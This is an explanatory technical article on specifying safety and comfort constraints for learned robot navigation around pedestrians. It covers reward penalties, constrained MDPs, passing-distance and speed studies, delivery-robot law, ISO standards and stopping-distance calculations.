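# Specifying and enforcing multiple safety constraints in learned robot navigation around people

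## What is learned robot navigation, and which constraints apply to it?

Robot navigation is the task of moving a robot to a goal without hitting anything. When the robot is alone, this is largely a matter of geometry. In hospital corridors, in shopping centres and on pavements, the obstacles are people, who turn, stop and react to the robot. They expect it not only to avoid collisions but also to leave them room, move at a moderate speed, make clear where it is going, and follow local habits of passing and yielding. An engineer can write rules for all this by hand. In learned navigation, the engineer instead trains a policy, a function that repeatedly turns what the robot senses into a motion command until the robot arrives. An expectation becomes a constraint when someone gives it a limit that the robot must meet. Otherwise it remains a preference, which the robot may trade against a shorter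 trip.

### What a policy senses, commands and learns

Policies differ considerably in their inputs. The policy in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) receives the position, velocity and body radius of the robot and each nearby person, plus the robot's goal and preferred speed. Separate software must extract the information about people from camera images or laser scans. The policy selects one of 80 velocities (five speeds in each of 16 directions). The policy in *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues, 2020) receives 128 raw distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar), the goal, and six waypoints from a route planner with a map. It outputs a linear velocity and a rate of turn. The scanner detects walls and door frames, which the first policy's inputs omit, but its readings don't distinguish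 people from other surfaces. Neither policy receives direct information about whether two people are talking, so applying a rule against driving between them would require guessing from their positions.

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning. At every time step a formula written by the designer yields a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below one:

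$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Chen and colleagues give the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. If the surface gap *g*, the distance between the robot's edge and the nearest person's, falls below 0.2 m, the robot receives −0.1 + *g*/2. In all other cases, it receives zero. Negative rewards are called penalties.

The alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, in which the policy copies recorded behaviour from a person or another algorithm. This speeds up early learning, but as Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues point out, the policy may act unsafely in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Many designers therefore combine the two methods. Chen and colleagues had their policy imitate 3,000 demonstration episodes and then practise for 10,000 more by reinforcement learning, which took about ten hours on a desktop processor.

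At the start of that training, the robot picked its actions at random half the time, and at the end it still did so one time in ten. This would be unsafe around real pedestrians, and the algorithm has to experience collisions to learn how bad they are, so the robot trains in simulated crowds. A simulator can also run several copies at once, restart after every crash, and report the exact distance to each person, which a real robot can only estimate. The drawback is that the policy adapts to whatever model controls the simulated people.

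### The people in the simulator

Two models are the usual choice. The older is the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, published in 1995. They describe a pedestrian as if forces were pushing on them, although the forces stand for motives and no physical push takes place. The pedestrian's preferred velocity **w** changes as

$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} = \frac{v^0\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \sum \mathbf{F}_{\text{people}} + \sum \mathbf{F}_{\text{walls}} + \sum \mathbf{F}_{\text{attractions}} + \text{fluctuations}$$

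The first term pulls the actual velocity **v** back towards the desired speed *v*⁰ in the desired direction **e** within a time τ. Helbing and Molnár set τ to 0.5 s and drew desired speeds around a mean of 1.34 m/s. A smaller τ makes walkers more aggressive. Repulsion from other people decays exponentially over a length of 0.3 m. Its contours are ellipses stretched along the other person's path, since that person needs space for the next step, and the repulsion is halved for anyone outside the walker's 200° field of view. With these few terms, and with attractions and fluctuations switched off, the simulated walkers formed lanes and took turns at a narrow door, although the model has no explicit rule for either behaviour. Helbing and Molnár proposed the model only for routine situations in which people react almost automatically.

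Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) is a geometric rule for choosing an agent's velocity. For each neighbour, the agent works out which velocities would soon lead to a collision. It rules those out and picks the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. The calculation assumes that each neighbour follows the same rule and will make its half of the avoiding move.

Tests by Chen and colleagues show how much that assumption matters. They released their simulator with their code under the name CrowdNav, and it became a common benchmark. The robot has to cross a crowd of simulated people, all driven by ORCA, who start around a circle of 4 m radius and head for the opposite side, so their paths cross near the middle. Over 500 random cases, a robot that also used ORCA reached its goal 99% of the time when the people reacted to it, though this was partly because the experimenters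 added an extra 0.1 m to the robot's radius in that condition. When the people could not see the robot, it succeeded 43% of the time and collided in all the other cases. Their best learned policy had a success rate of 1.00 in both conditions. That is a strong result within the benchmark, but the simulated people avoid one another by one known rule and never stop because they are distracted.

CrowdNav built on two years of earlier work, which addressed collision avoidance first and social conventions second. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CADRL, a method that trained pairs of simulated agents to get past each other. On the harder random cases, its agents lost over 26% less time than ORCA agents. Equal CADRL agents tended to pass each other on the right, but agents of different size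 and speed passed on the left, and the designers could not control which side they chose. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) added this control through the reward. Its method, SA-CADRL, penalises an agent when, for instance, an oncoming agent is one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to the right, a position associated with passing on the wrong side. After 700 training episodes, the policy passed on the right in every validation case, and a mirrored penalty produced a left-handed policy. With penalty zones 30% smaller, training took 1,250 episodes, while larger zones could prevent it from converging. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presented a further version that relaxed the assumptions about how other agents behave. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues then applied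 learned navigation indoors. They trained a policy on a corridor, a doorway and a crossing, and it succeeded in about 95% of runs in three new simulated layouts. More recently, *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) used CADRL to generate demonstrations for newer policies to imitate.

### One requirement, written three ways

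All of these systems express what people want as penalties, but there are two other ways to express it, and the choice determines what the designer can promise. Suppose the requirement is that the robot keep a surface gap of at least 0.5 m, and let *g*ₜ be the gap at time step *t*.

As a **penalty**, the requirement joins the reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - w\,\max(0,\; 0.5 - g_t)$$

The weight *w* sets how much reward the policy loses for coming close to people. If *w* is 1 and the goal is worth 1, ten steps at a gap of 0.4 m cancel the reward for arriving (ignoring discounting), and the policy will come that close whenever a detour would lose more reward. The designer can't tell from *w* how often this will happen, and has to train, measure, change *w* and train again. In CrowdNav, where the penalty starts at 0.2 m, the best policy still spent 3% of its time inside that distance.

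As a **cost with a limit**, the requirement gets an account of its own. Let *c*ₜ be 1 when *g*ₜ is under 0.5 m and 0 otherwise, and demand

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le 2$$

The designer now sets the limit directly, at an average of two time steps too close to a person per trip. No gain in speed can justify exceeding it. But because the limit applies to the average, a robot that makes nine clean trips and spends 20 steps too close on the tenth still complies. A step at 0.49 m also counts the same as one at 0.05 m, unless the designer makes the count grow with the depth of the intrusion.

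As a **hard constraint**, the requirement reads

$$g_t \ge 0.5 \quad \text{for every } t$$

and no price or average enters. The difficulty is that people move too. Someone can walk right up to a stationary robot, so a hard constraint on the gap needs an assumption about people, or else a rewording that covers only what the robot does. It can also rule out everything. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a robot and a person each 0.6 m across can have at most 0.3 m between them. The rule then forbids passing, and the robot may freeze, that is, stop although a way through exists.

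A soft constraint is one that the robot may break at a price or by a limited amount, which takes in both the penalty and any cost whose limit is above zero. The slide from hard to soft is easy to miss. In the CADRL paper, Chen and colleagues first pose the problem with a hard constraint: the distance between two agents' centres must never be less than the sum of their radii. A page later, to make the problem learnable, they replace it with −0.25 for a collision and a smaller penalty below 0.2 m. From then on a collision is expensive, and nothing in the mathematics forbids it. (They also print the smaller penalty as −0.1 − *g*/2, which would punish a wide gap more than a narrow one. The CrowdNav paper has a plus sign, presumably what they meant.)

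### Several costs at once

People want more than one thing of a robot, and the cost form extends to any number of them. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. A CMDP adds cost functions *C*₁ to *C*ₘ and a limit ℓᵢ for each. In the form set out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the problem is

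$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_{i,t}\Big] \le \ell_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,m$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected total of every cost within its limit. One cost might count steps with too small a gap, another steps above a speed limit, and a third passes on the wrong side. Because each cost has its own limit, doing well on one cannot offset doing badly on another, as it can when a designer adds several penalties into a single reward. Training methods commonly enforce the limits with adjustable penalty weights, known as Lagrange multipliers.

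The discount in a CMDP gives later violations less weight. With γ at 0.99, a violation 100 steps into a trip counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start, even though it is no less serious for the person affected. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses the average cost per step, which weights all moments equally. The limit in a CMDP also applies to expected cost, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still treats as the standard form, so a policy can meet the limit on average with nine clean trips and one bad one. If the limits conflict, no policy satisfies them all and the problem has no solution.

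### What people ask for, and who can measure it

The fullest list of what such limits might cover comes from a group of researchers who met at a symposium in 2022. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, published in 2025, name eight principles:

- safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings
- comfort: do not cause annoyance or stress
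- legibility: move so that others can infer the goal
- politeness: be considerate, for instance by not cutting people off
- social competency: follow social, political and legal norms for sharing space
- understanding other agents: predict and accommodate what they do
- proactivity: take the initiative to prevent or resolve a deadlock
- contextual appropriateness: fit the behaviour to the place, the task and the people

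Most of these goals are too broad for numerical limits, so a designer who wants to set limits has to regroup them by the quantity being limited. Task time also belongs in the table, even though it is not a separate principle, because a robot has to reach its destination to be useful.

| Constraint on | Principles behind it | What trajectories alone can give | What needs people's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
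| Distance | Safety, comfort | Collisions, smallest gap, share of the trip spent too close | Which gap feels too small |
| Speed | Safety, comfort | Speed, acceleration, jerk, time to collision | Whether the approach feels threatening |
| Readable intent | Legibility, proactivity | Rough proxies, such as where the robot enters a person's field of view | Whether observers infer the goal, and how soon |
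| Conventions and groups | Politeness, social competency, understanding others | Side of passing, once someone has stated the local rule | Whether the robot was rude; often, who belongs together |
| Task time | The navigation task itself | Time to goal, path length, time spent stalled | Little, apart from how long a wait is acceptable |

Collisions are easier to measure than comfort or politeness. A robot's trajectory shows how far it stayed from people, but only people can say whether that distance was comfortable, since Francis and colleagues define comfort by human reactions. They write that politeness often requires human evaluation too. The metrics they recommend can be computed from recorded motion and cover success, collisions, time, speed, jerk and distance to people, but not legibility or politeness. For those two, they regard ratings by the people who met the robot as the gold standard,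 though they concede that surveys are expensive and hard to reproduce. Metrics learned from human ratings are a compromise that they did not yet consider ready.

It is easy to substitute a computable number for a judgement without examining how the choice of number affects the result. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the CrowdNav reward, which has a penalty below 0.2 m, and reshapes it to favour smoothly curving paths. Its evaluation counts a person as discomforted when the robot comes within 0.5 m, so between 0.2 m and 0.5 m it records a fault that the CrowdNav formula does not penalise. The paper then combines safety, success, comfort, trajectory quality and efficiency into one score with weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. The order is reasonable, but the weights are fixed,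 whereas Francis and colleagues set them according to context. In their example, a hospital robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, and politeness matters less than arriving. The same robot delivering mail would need different limits in the same corridor.

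## How close and how fast may a robot pass a person?

A robot's designer has to start from a passing distance and a speed. The distances come from comfort experiments, in which researchers drive a robot past volunteers and ask how it felt. Laws and safety standards are based on injury and right of way, and deal mostly with speed and the ability to stop. The resulting numbers differ a good deal, but all the distances are larger than the 0.2 m at which the CrowdNav reward begins to penalise closeness.

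### Zones between people, and around robots

Most work on comfortable distance goes back to the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who in the 1960s founded proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them. Hall used observation and interviews to describe four zones, drawn as circles around a person. The intimate zone reaches out to 45 cm and is for embracing or whispering. The personal zone runs from 45 cm to 1.2 m, roughly the range in which two people can still touch fingers. The social zone extends to 3.5 m and is for conversation, and the public zone beyond it is for speeches. Hall warned that the figures vary between cultures and individuals.

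Hall's distances of 45 cm and 1.2 m don't transfer directly to robots, because his zones describe how people interact with one another, and a delivery robot trying to get past isn't interacting in any of those ways. The distances measured with robots also vary widely. In one series of approach tests, about 40% of participants were content to have a robot within the 45 cm that Hall reserved for intimates, perhaps because they didn't regard it as a social being. In another, older people stopped a small humanoid 1.6 to 1.8 m away, further than they would usually keep a person. People also forgive a robot some intrusions that they would resent from a human. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, note that many robotics studies still use Hall's zones.

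### What people report when a robot passes

Experimenters in Eindhoven had 41 people stand still in a laboratory, one at a time, while a robot drove past at 0.35 m/s in front of them, behind them, or to one side. Each person rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each of 24 passes. For 20 of them, the robot was Pepper, a wheeled humanoid 48 cm wide, which passed at 50, 70 or 90 cm from centre to centre. For the other 21, it was a plain transport vehicle 65 cm wide, and the experimenters added 10 cm to each distance, which kept the surface gaps comparable.

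Comfort rose with distance for both robots. Whether the robot was on the left or right made no difference, but people were less comfortable when it was behind them. Pepper's average comfort rating was 4.19 behind and 5.47 in front, and the transport vehicle's was 4.87 behind and 5.36 in front. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot behind them and feel the floor vibrate but couldn't see where it was going. Personal space around a standing person therefore seems to extend further behind them than in front. The shape may well be different for someone walking, who needs room for the next step.

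For each side of the body the experimenters fitted a curve relating comfort *C* to the distance *d* between centres:

$$C(d) = 1 + a\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *a* sets how high comfort can rise, and σ sets how much distance that takes. For Pepper passing on the right, *a* is 6.15 and σ is 47 cm. Half of Pepper's width plus half of the average participant's shoulder width is about 45 cm, so subtracting that from *d* gives the gap between robot and person. The curve predicts a rating of 3.6 at a gap of 5 cm, 4.8 at 20 cm, and 6.1 at 45 cm. Behind the person, it levels off just below 5.

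This gives a first check on the 0.2 m distance used in crowd-navigation rewards. A robot that passes at exactly 0.2 m gets no penalty, but the comfort of the person beside it is only a little above the middle of the scale, and another 25 cm would raise it by more than a point. An earlier hallway test, cited by Jafari and colleagues, compared passing distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m, and ordinary users rated 0.4 m highest. Neither set of ratings indicates that discomfort begins at 0.2 m.

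The measurements don't single out any other distance either, because the curve is smooth. The designer has to decide which rating is good enough. If 3.80 is enough, Pepper may pass on the right with a gap of about 7 cm, but a rating of 5.55 requires about 33 cm. The measurements can inform this decision, but the designer still has to judge how much the person's comfort matters compared with the robot's errand.

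Standing still on taped footprints is also unlike most encounters with a robot. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), Neggers and colleagues had people walk down a corridor as the robot passed, and in a second experiment they varied its speed and compared oncoming passes with overtaking. Walkers gave somewhat higher comfort ratings than people who stood still, possibly because they felt free to step aside. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social robot navigation, gives the main result on speed, which is that a faster robot is generally less comfortable at small distances. The same kind of curve fitted every combination of speed and manoeuvre, but with different parameters. Because the gap people want depends on the robot's speed, a fixed minimum gap is the wrong kind of rule. The review also reports that several experiments found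 discomfort when the robot moved too slowly as well as too fast.

### Projected time to collision

One way to put distance and speed into a single number is to ask how soon the two would meet. On a straight line, the time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. In a hallway, though, a robot and a walker who are about to pass side by side may never be on a collision course, and the ordinary time to collision is then infinite even if they brush sleeves. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, use a projected time to collision instead, which they had earlier tried on electric scooters. It counts only the part of the relative velocity that lies along the line between the two:

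$$t_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{person}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{robot}}$$

The vector **d** points from the person to the robot. The value falls as they approach each other, reaches a minimum shortly before they are level, and then rises sharply as the motion along the line of sight approaches zero. Jafari and colleagues compare the minimum over the whole encounter, *T*ₚ, with comfort.

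A simple case shows what *T*ₚ rewards. Suppose the two move on parallel straight lines a sideways distance *y* apart, closing at a combined speed *V*. When the robot is still a distance *x* ahead, the formula gives (*x*² + *y*²)/(*xV*). This is smallest at *x* = *y*, so

$$T_p = \frac{2y}{V}$$

Doubling the closing speed has the same effect as halving the sideways distance. A robot at 1.4 m/s meeting a walker at 1.34 m/s, with 0.95 m between their paths, has a *T*ₚ of about 0.7 s.

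The experiment itself took place in a hallway 3.2 m wide. A robot weighing 25 kg and a volunteer walked or drove towards each other and passed. There were 32 volunteers, mostly young and mostly already familiar with mobile robots, and the robot moved in one of four ways:

- SFM: the social force model steered it, with repulsion that depends on distance.
- TSFM: the same model steered it, but with repulsion that depends on projected time to collision.
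- R14: a human operator steered it by remote control at a constant 1.4 m/s.
- R28: an operator steered it at a constant 2.8 m/s.

SFM and TSFM are formulas whose parameters the experimenters tuned in simulation, not learned policies. The ratings are still relevant to learned policies because they concern what a reward or a limit should measure. Each volunteer experienced both automatic methods and one of the two remote-controlled speeds, in random order, with five consecutive runs of each. The volunteers believed that the robot was always driving itself. After each run, they rated four statements from 1 to 5: they had felt comfortable, the motion was smooth, the distance was appropriate, and the speed felt comfortable. The experimenters lost the motion data from three of the 480 runs.

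| | Speed near the person (m/s) | Smallest distance (m) | *T*ₚ (s) | Comfort | Smoothness | Distance rating | Speed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R14 | 1.42 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 4.04 | 4.43 | 3.81 | 4.28 |
| R28 | 2.85 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 3.54 | 4.31 | 3.55 | 3.17 |
| TSFM | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| SFM | 1.85 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.97 | 3.92 | 2.86 | 3.19 |

(All figures are averages over runs. With a walker at 1.34 m/s, the 2*y*/*V* rule comes within 0.05 s of the measured *T*ₚ for three of the four rows, and is too low for SFM, whose path was presumably less straight.)

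People were more comfortable with TSFM than with SFM, the other automatic method, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This was largely because TSFM slowed the robot down. Its repulsive force, in newtons, is exp((2.5 − *t*)/0.3), where *t* is the projected time to collision in seconds, and the robot's target speed drops as the force grows. The target speed is 2.5 m/s in an empty hallway. At one second to collision, the force is about 150 N and the target speed falls below 0.9 m/s. At 0.7 s, the robot almost stops. SFM drove past the person more than twice as fast, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of measuring time rather than distance. In simulation, the two methods had looked nearly equal on both comfort and speed. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that retuning SFM after testing it with real people might have closed the gap, but they chose not to.

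The remote-controlled robot's success is more surprising. At 1.4 m/s, it passed people at about the same distance as TSFM but twice as fast and with a shorter *T*ₚ, and people still preferred it. If comfort depended only on distance, speed and time to collision, people should have preferred TSFM. The tests don't fully support the claim in the paper's introduction that both automatic methods are inferior to remote control in general. R14 beat SFM easily and TSFM narrowly (*p* = 0.05, one of six pairs compared). R28 tied with TSFM (*p* = 0.87), and its lead over SFM could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

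Jafari and colleagues attribute the advantage to smoothness. Volunteers rated both remote-controlled conditions as smoother than both automatic ones, and in a sample run TSFM braked from 2.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s before it began to steer around the person. In an outdoor trial, TSFM stopped in front of a group, backed up slightly and set off again. An operator who can't change the speed has to avoid people by steering alone, which probably looks more like what a considerate cyclist does. But smoothness can't be the full explanation, because people found SFM smoother than TSFM and liked it less. Jafari and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of a movement make it feel smooth.

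A run with SFM also suggests that people may have responded to whether the robot anticipated their movements, though the experiment did not test this. The robot held its course until late, and the volunteer, seeing no reaction, switched to the other side of the hallway just as the robot moved there too. Neither automatic method predicts where the person will go, but a human operator does so without trying. In pilot runs the operators kept slowing down, so the experimenters fixed the speeds. R14 and R28 therefore do not show the best that a human driver can do.

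Jafari and colleagues prove stability in the sense that the robot's speed and rate of turn stay bounded, assuming pedestrians can put only a limited amount of energy into the system. The proof does not establish a minimum distance between the robot and a person, so the word "stability" in the paper's title can mislead.

### Can a robot predict comfort from its own motion?

In the paper on prediction, Jafari and colleagues look more closely at the remote-controlled runs. The number, ages and ratings of the volunteers match, so the two papers appear to share their data and should not count as independent confirmation. Jafari and colleagues correlated comfort with six variables. *T*ₚ had the strongest association, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by smallest distance at 0.22 and speed at 0.21. The sideways distance and the sharpest curve in the robot's path had no statistically reliable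 effect. These associations are modest, and much of what people felt was unrelated to the measured motion.

They then built three predictors of whether a person would give a rating of at least 4. The first predicts comfort if the robot stayed at least 1.0 m away, the second if *T*ₚ was at least 0.7 s, and the third adds up points for all six variables. The third is the best, with an odds ratio of 3.67. The abstract describes this as making comfort almost four times more likely, but 78% of the people it classed as comfortable were comfortable (64 of 82), against 49% of the others (31 of 63). It also classed 18 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters as comfortable. The paper's performance table swaps precision and recall, and it gives a specificity of 51% where the counts give 64%. The experimenters chose the thresholds using the same runs they tested them on, so the predictors would probably do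 worse on new people.

The distance rule produces many false alarms. Of the 83 people it flagged as uncomfortable because the robot came within 1.0 m, 48 were comfortable. A robot that treated one metre as a hard constraint would make many unnecessary detours and would freeze in a narrow corridor. With a threshold on *T*ₚ, the robot could instead slow down where it has no room to swerve. By the 2*y*/*V* rule, a *T*ₚ of 0.7 s requires 0.82 m of sideways distance at a robot speed of 1.0 m/s, and 1.45 m at 2.8 m/s. But in these data the 0.7 s threshold did not separate comfortable from uncomfortable people significantly better than chance (*p* = 0.12), so this type of rule is promising but does not yet have a reliable threshold.

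Jafari and colleagues report that people's comfort rises sharply at a distance of around 0.5 m and improves little beyond that, and they recommend that robots stay more than 0.5 m away. Their comparison with other work points to a similar range. When human operators drove a robot considerately past people, the smallest distance averaged 1.06 m, and when they drove inconsiderately it averaged 0.56 m. A learned policy trained on varied simulated pedestrians averaged 0.59 m, and ORCA averaged 0.48 m in the same tests. The speeds and set-ups differed, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods. They do suggest that learned and geometric planners pass people about as closely as human operators do when driving inconsiderately.

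These values may not be directly comparable with the 0.2 m in the CrowdNav reward, which is the gap between the surfaces of the robot and the person. Jafari and colleagues report the distance given by the robot's sensors and do not describe subtracting the width of either body, so the actual gap may have been smaller. The Eindhoven ratings do not have this ambiguity, and they changed steeply with distance around a 0.2 m gap. Whichever way the Jafari distances were measured, a policy can earn a perfect comfort score from the CrowdNav reward while people would still prefer more room.

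### Speed and yielding in the law

A robot that leaves the building comes under traffic law, which in the United States is largely a matter for the states. The usual legal term for a delivery robot on a pavement is "personal delivery device". The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026), for example, defines this as a device that travels at 20 mph (8.9 m/s) or less, weighs under 500 pounds (227 kg) without its cargo, and operates with remote human support and supervision.

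The speed limit depends on the place. In a "nonpedestrian area", which includes bicycle lanes, shoulders and the sides of roads, the device may go up to 20 mph. The bill does not change the state's separate rule for pavements and crossings. Its main effect is to open more roads to the devices, by raising the highest posted limit of the roads they may use from 35 mph to 55 mph. It also drops the ban on crossing faster roads at intersections and the requirement to display lights at night. Towns could previously prohibit the devices in the interest of public safety, but under the bill they may only regulate them. The enrolled text, the version that passed both chambers, was to take effect when the governor signed it or, without a signature, when the time for signing ran out.

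A device must yield to all other lawful traffic, including pedestrians, or at least not obstruct their right of way, and it must not "unreasonably interfere" with them. It has the rights and duties of a pedestrian or cyclist in the same position, except for duties that can't apply to a machine or would burden its operation unreasonably. These duties specify no passing distance, so a robot that passes at 0.2 m without slowing anyone down arguably complies. An engineer can easily turn the 20 mph limit into a hard constraint, since the robot controls its own speed and can measure it. The yielding duty is harder to enforce, because a court would judge it by what happened to the other person, and the robot would have to estimate beforehand who is about to move into the space.

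The speed limit protects people less than one might expect. At 20 mph, a device is moving three times as fast as R28 and twelve times as fast as TSFM when it passed someone. Comfort research offers no guidance at such speeds, where what matters is whether the device can stop.

### The safety standards

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or a customer makes them binding, but manufacturers rarely ignore them. Two are relevant here, but only one fully covers a robot that drives among the public.

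ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for service robots in homes and commercial use, excluding industrial and medical applications. The current edition dates from 2014. In mid-June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions under which robot and person come into physical contact, and adds material on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control system parts whose failure could hurt someone. Because the requirements start from contact, the standard addresses injury, and a robot could presumably meet it while still making people nearby uneasy.

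ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, mainly arms. Part 1 deals with the robot's design and manufacture. Part 2 deals with its installation in a workplace, and requires whoever puts the system together to assess the risks and provide safeguards. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition spells out functional-safety requirements that the 2011 edition left implicit. It also adds classes of robot with test methods for each, and cybersecurity requirements where a breach could endanger people. It incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A commenter under the article, quoting the new definition, points out that an arm on a mobile platform can now count as an industrial robot, but that hazards from the platform's own movement remain outside the standard. On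 that reading, ISO 10218 does not directly apply to a mobile robot in a shopping centre.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

What a mobile robot can borrow from the industrial rules is a piece of reasoning. ISO/TS 15066 describes a way of working called speed and separation monitoring, in which an arm may move freely as long as a person is far enough away, and has to stop before they touch. "Far enough" is the protective separation distance. While the robot notices the person and brakes, both of them keep moving, and the distance has to cover both movements:

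$$S = \underbrace{v_h\,(T_r + T_s)}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{v_r T_r}_{\text{robot reacting}} + \underbrace{\frac{v_r^2}{2b}}_{\text{robot braking}} + \text{margins}, \qquad T_s = \frac{v_r}{b}$$

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *T*ᵣ its reaction time, *b* its braking deceleration and *T*ₛ the time it takes to stop. The margins allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and for a hand or arm that reaches into the space before the sensor detects it. The braking expression assumes constant deceleration; manufacturers of real robot arms supply measured stopping data.

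Applying this to a mobile robot is an illustration, and no standard discussed here prescribes it for robots in corridors. Take a person walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace, a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 2 m/s². Before any margins, the distances in metres are:

| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Robot's travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
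| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.28 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 1.91 |
| 2.8 m/s | 2.40 | 0.28 | 1.96 | 4.64 |
| 8.9 m/s (20 mph) | 7.31 | 0.89 | 19.98 | 28.2 |

At walking speeds, most of the separation distance allows for the person's movement. A robot at 1.0 m/s travels only 0.35 m before it stops, and the remaining 0.96 m is how far a person may walk towards it in the meantime. Stronger braking helps mainly by shortening that time. At 4 m/s², the total for 1.0 m/s falls from 1.31 to 0.79 m. With the original braking, doubling the reaction time to 0.2 s raises the total to 1.57 m, and a policy that needs several camera frames to recognise a person can easily take that long. At 20 mph, the robot's own braking takes up most of the 28 m.

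The formula also gives the highest speed allowed for a given gap. At a gap of 0.5 m, the robot may travel at about 0.34 m/s, which happens to be almost exactly the speed used in the Eindhoven experiments. At 0.2 m, the distance used in the CrowdNav reward, the limit is 0.04 m/s, so the robot should already have stopped.

The separation formula is far stricter than what people ask for. R14, the condition that volunteers liked best, came within 0.95 m at 1.4 m/s, half the distance the formula requires. Only TSFM would have satisfied it on average, keeping 0.99 m where 0.94 m was needed, and people rated it lower. The gap arises because the volunteers knew they were going to walk past the robot and were judging a cooperative pass, while the formula covers somebody who turns and walks into the robot's path at the worst moment. Planning for that at every encounter would slow a robot to a crawl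 in any busy corridor, but never planning for it would sooner or later lead the robot to hit someone who had not agreed to cooperate, such as a child. A designer might reasonably apply the stopping rule only to the space straight ahead of the robot and use comfort data for people to the side, although a person at the side can step in front within a second.

The formula also doesn't prevent all contact. It ensures that the robot has stopped by the time of contact, but the person may still walk into it. Walking into a stopped wheeled robot is usually harmless. A humanoid or four-legged robot, however, has to keep balancing and may topple if its power is cut, so an emergency stop can itself be dangerous. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), a report on safety standards for humanoids, describes ISO 25785-1, a project to address this hazard. It covers industrial mobile robots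 that need active control to stay upright, regardless of how many legs they have, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, expects publication around May 2028.

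## Can people tell what the robot is about to do?

The separation distances in the last section protect a person who walks into the robot's path. Some people will do so because they misjudge where the robot is going, like the volunteer in Jafari's hallway who changed sides just as the robot did. Motion that shows the robot's direction early could prevent some of these encounters, so the robot would have to brake less often.

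### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of motion. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the robot's intent from it quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the intent would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to the handwriting in your diary, which your friends would expect to be a scrawl but would find hard to read. Similarly, a robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring bottles is predictable, but for the first half of the reach it could be going for either. If it swings wide of the wrong bottle, the observer can identify the target sooner, but the motion is less predictable.

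In symbols, let ξ be the path seen so far and *g* an intent. Predictable motion maximises *P*(ξ | *g*), the probability of the path given the intent. Legible motion maximises *P*(*g* | ξ), the probability of the intent given the path. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(g \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(\xi \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

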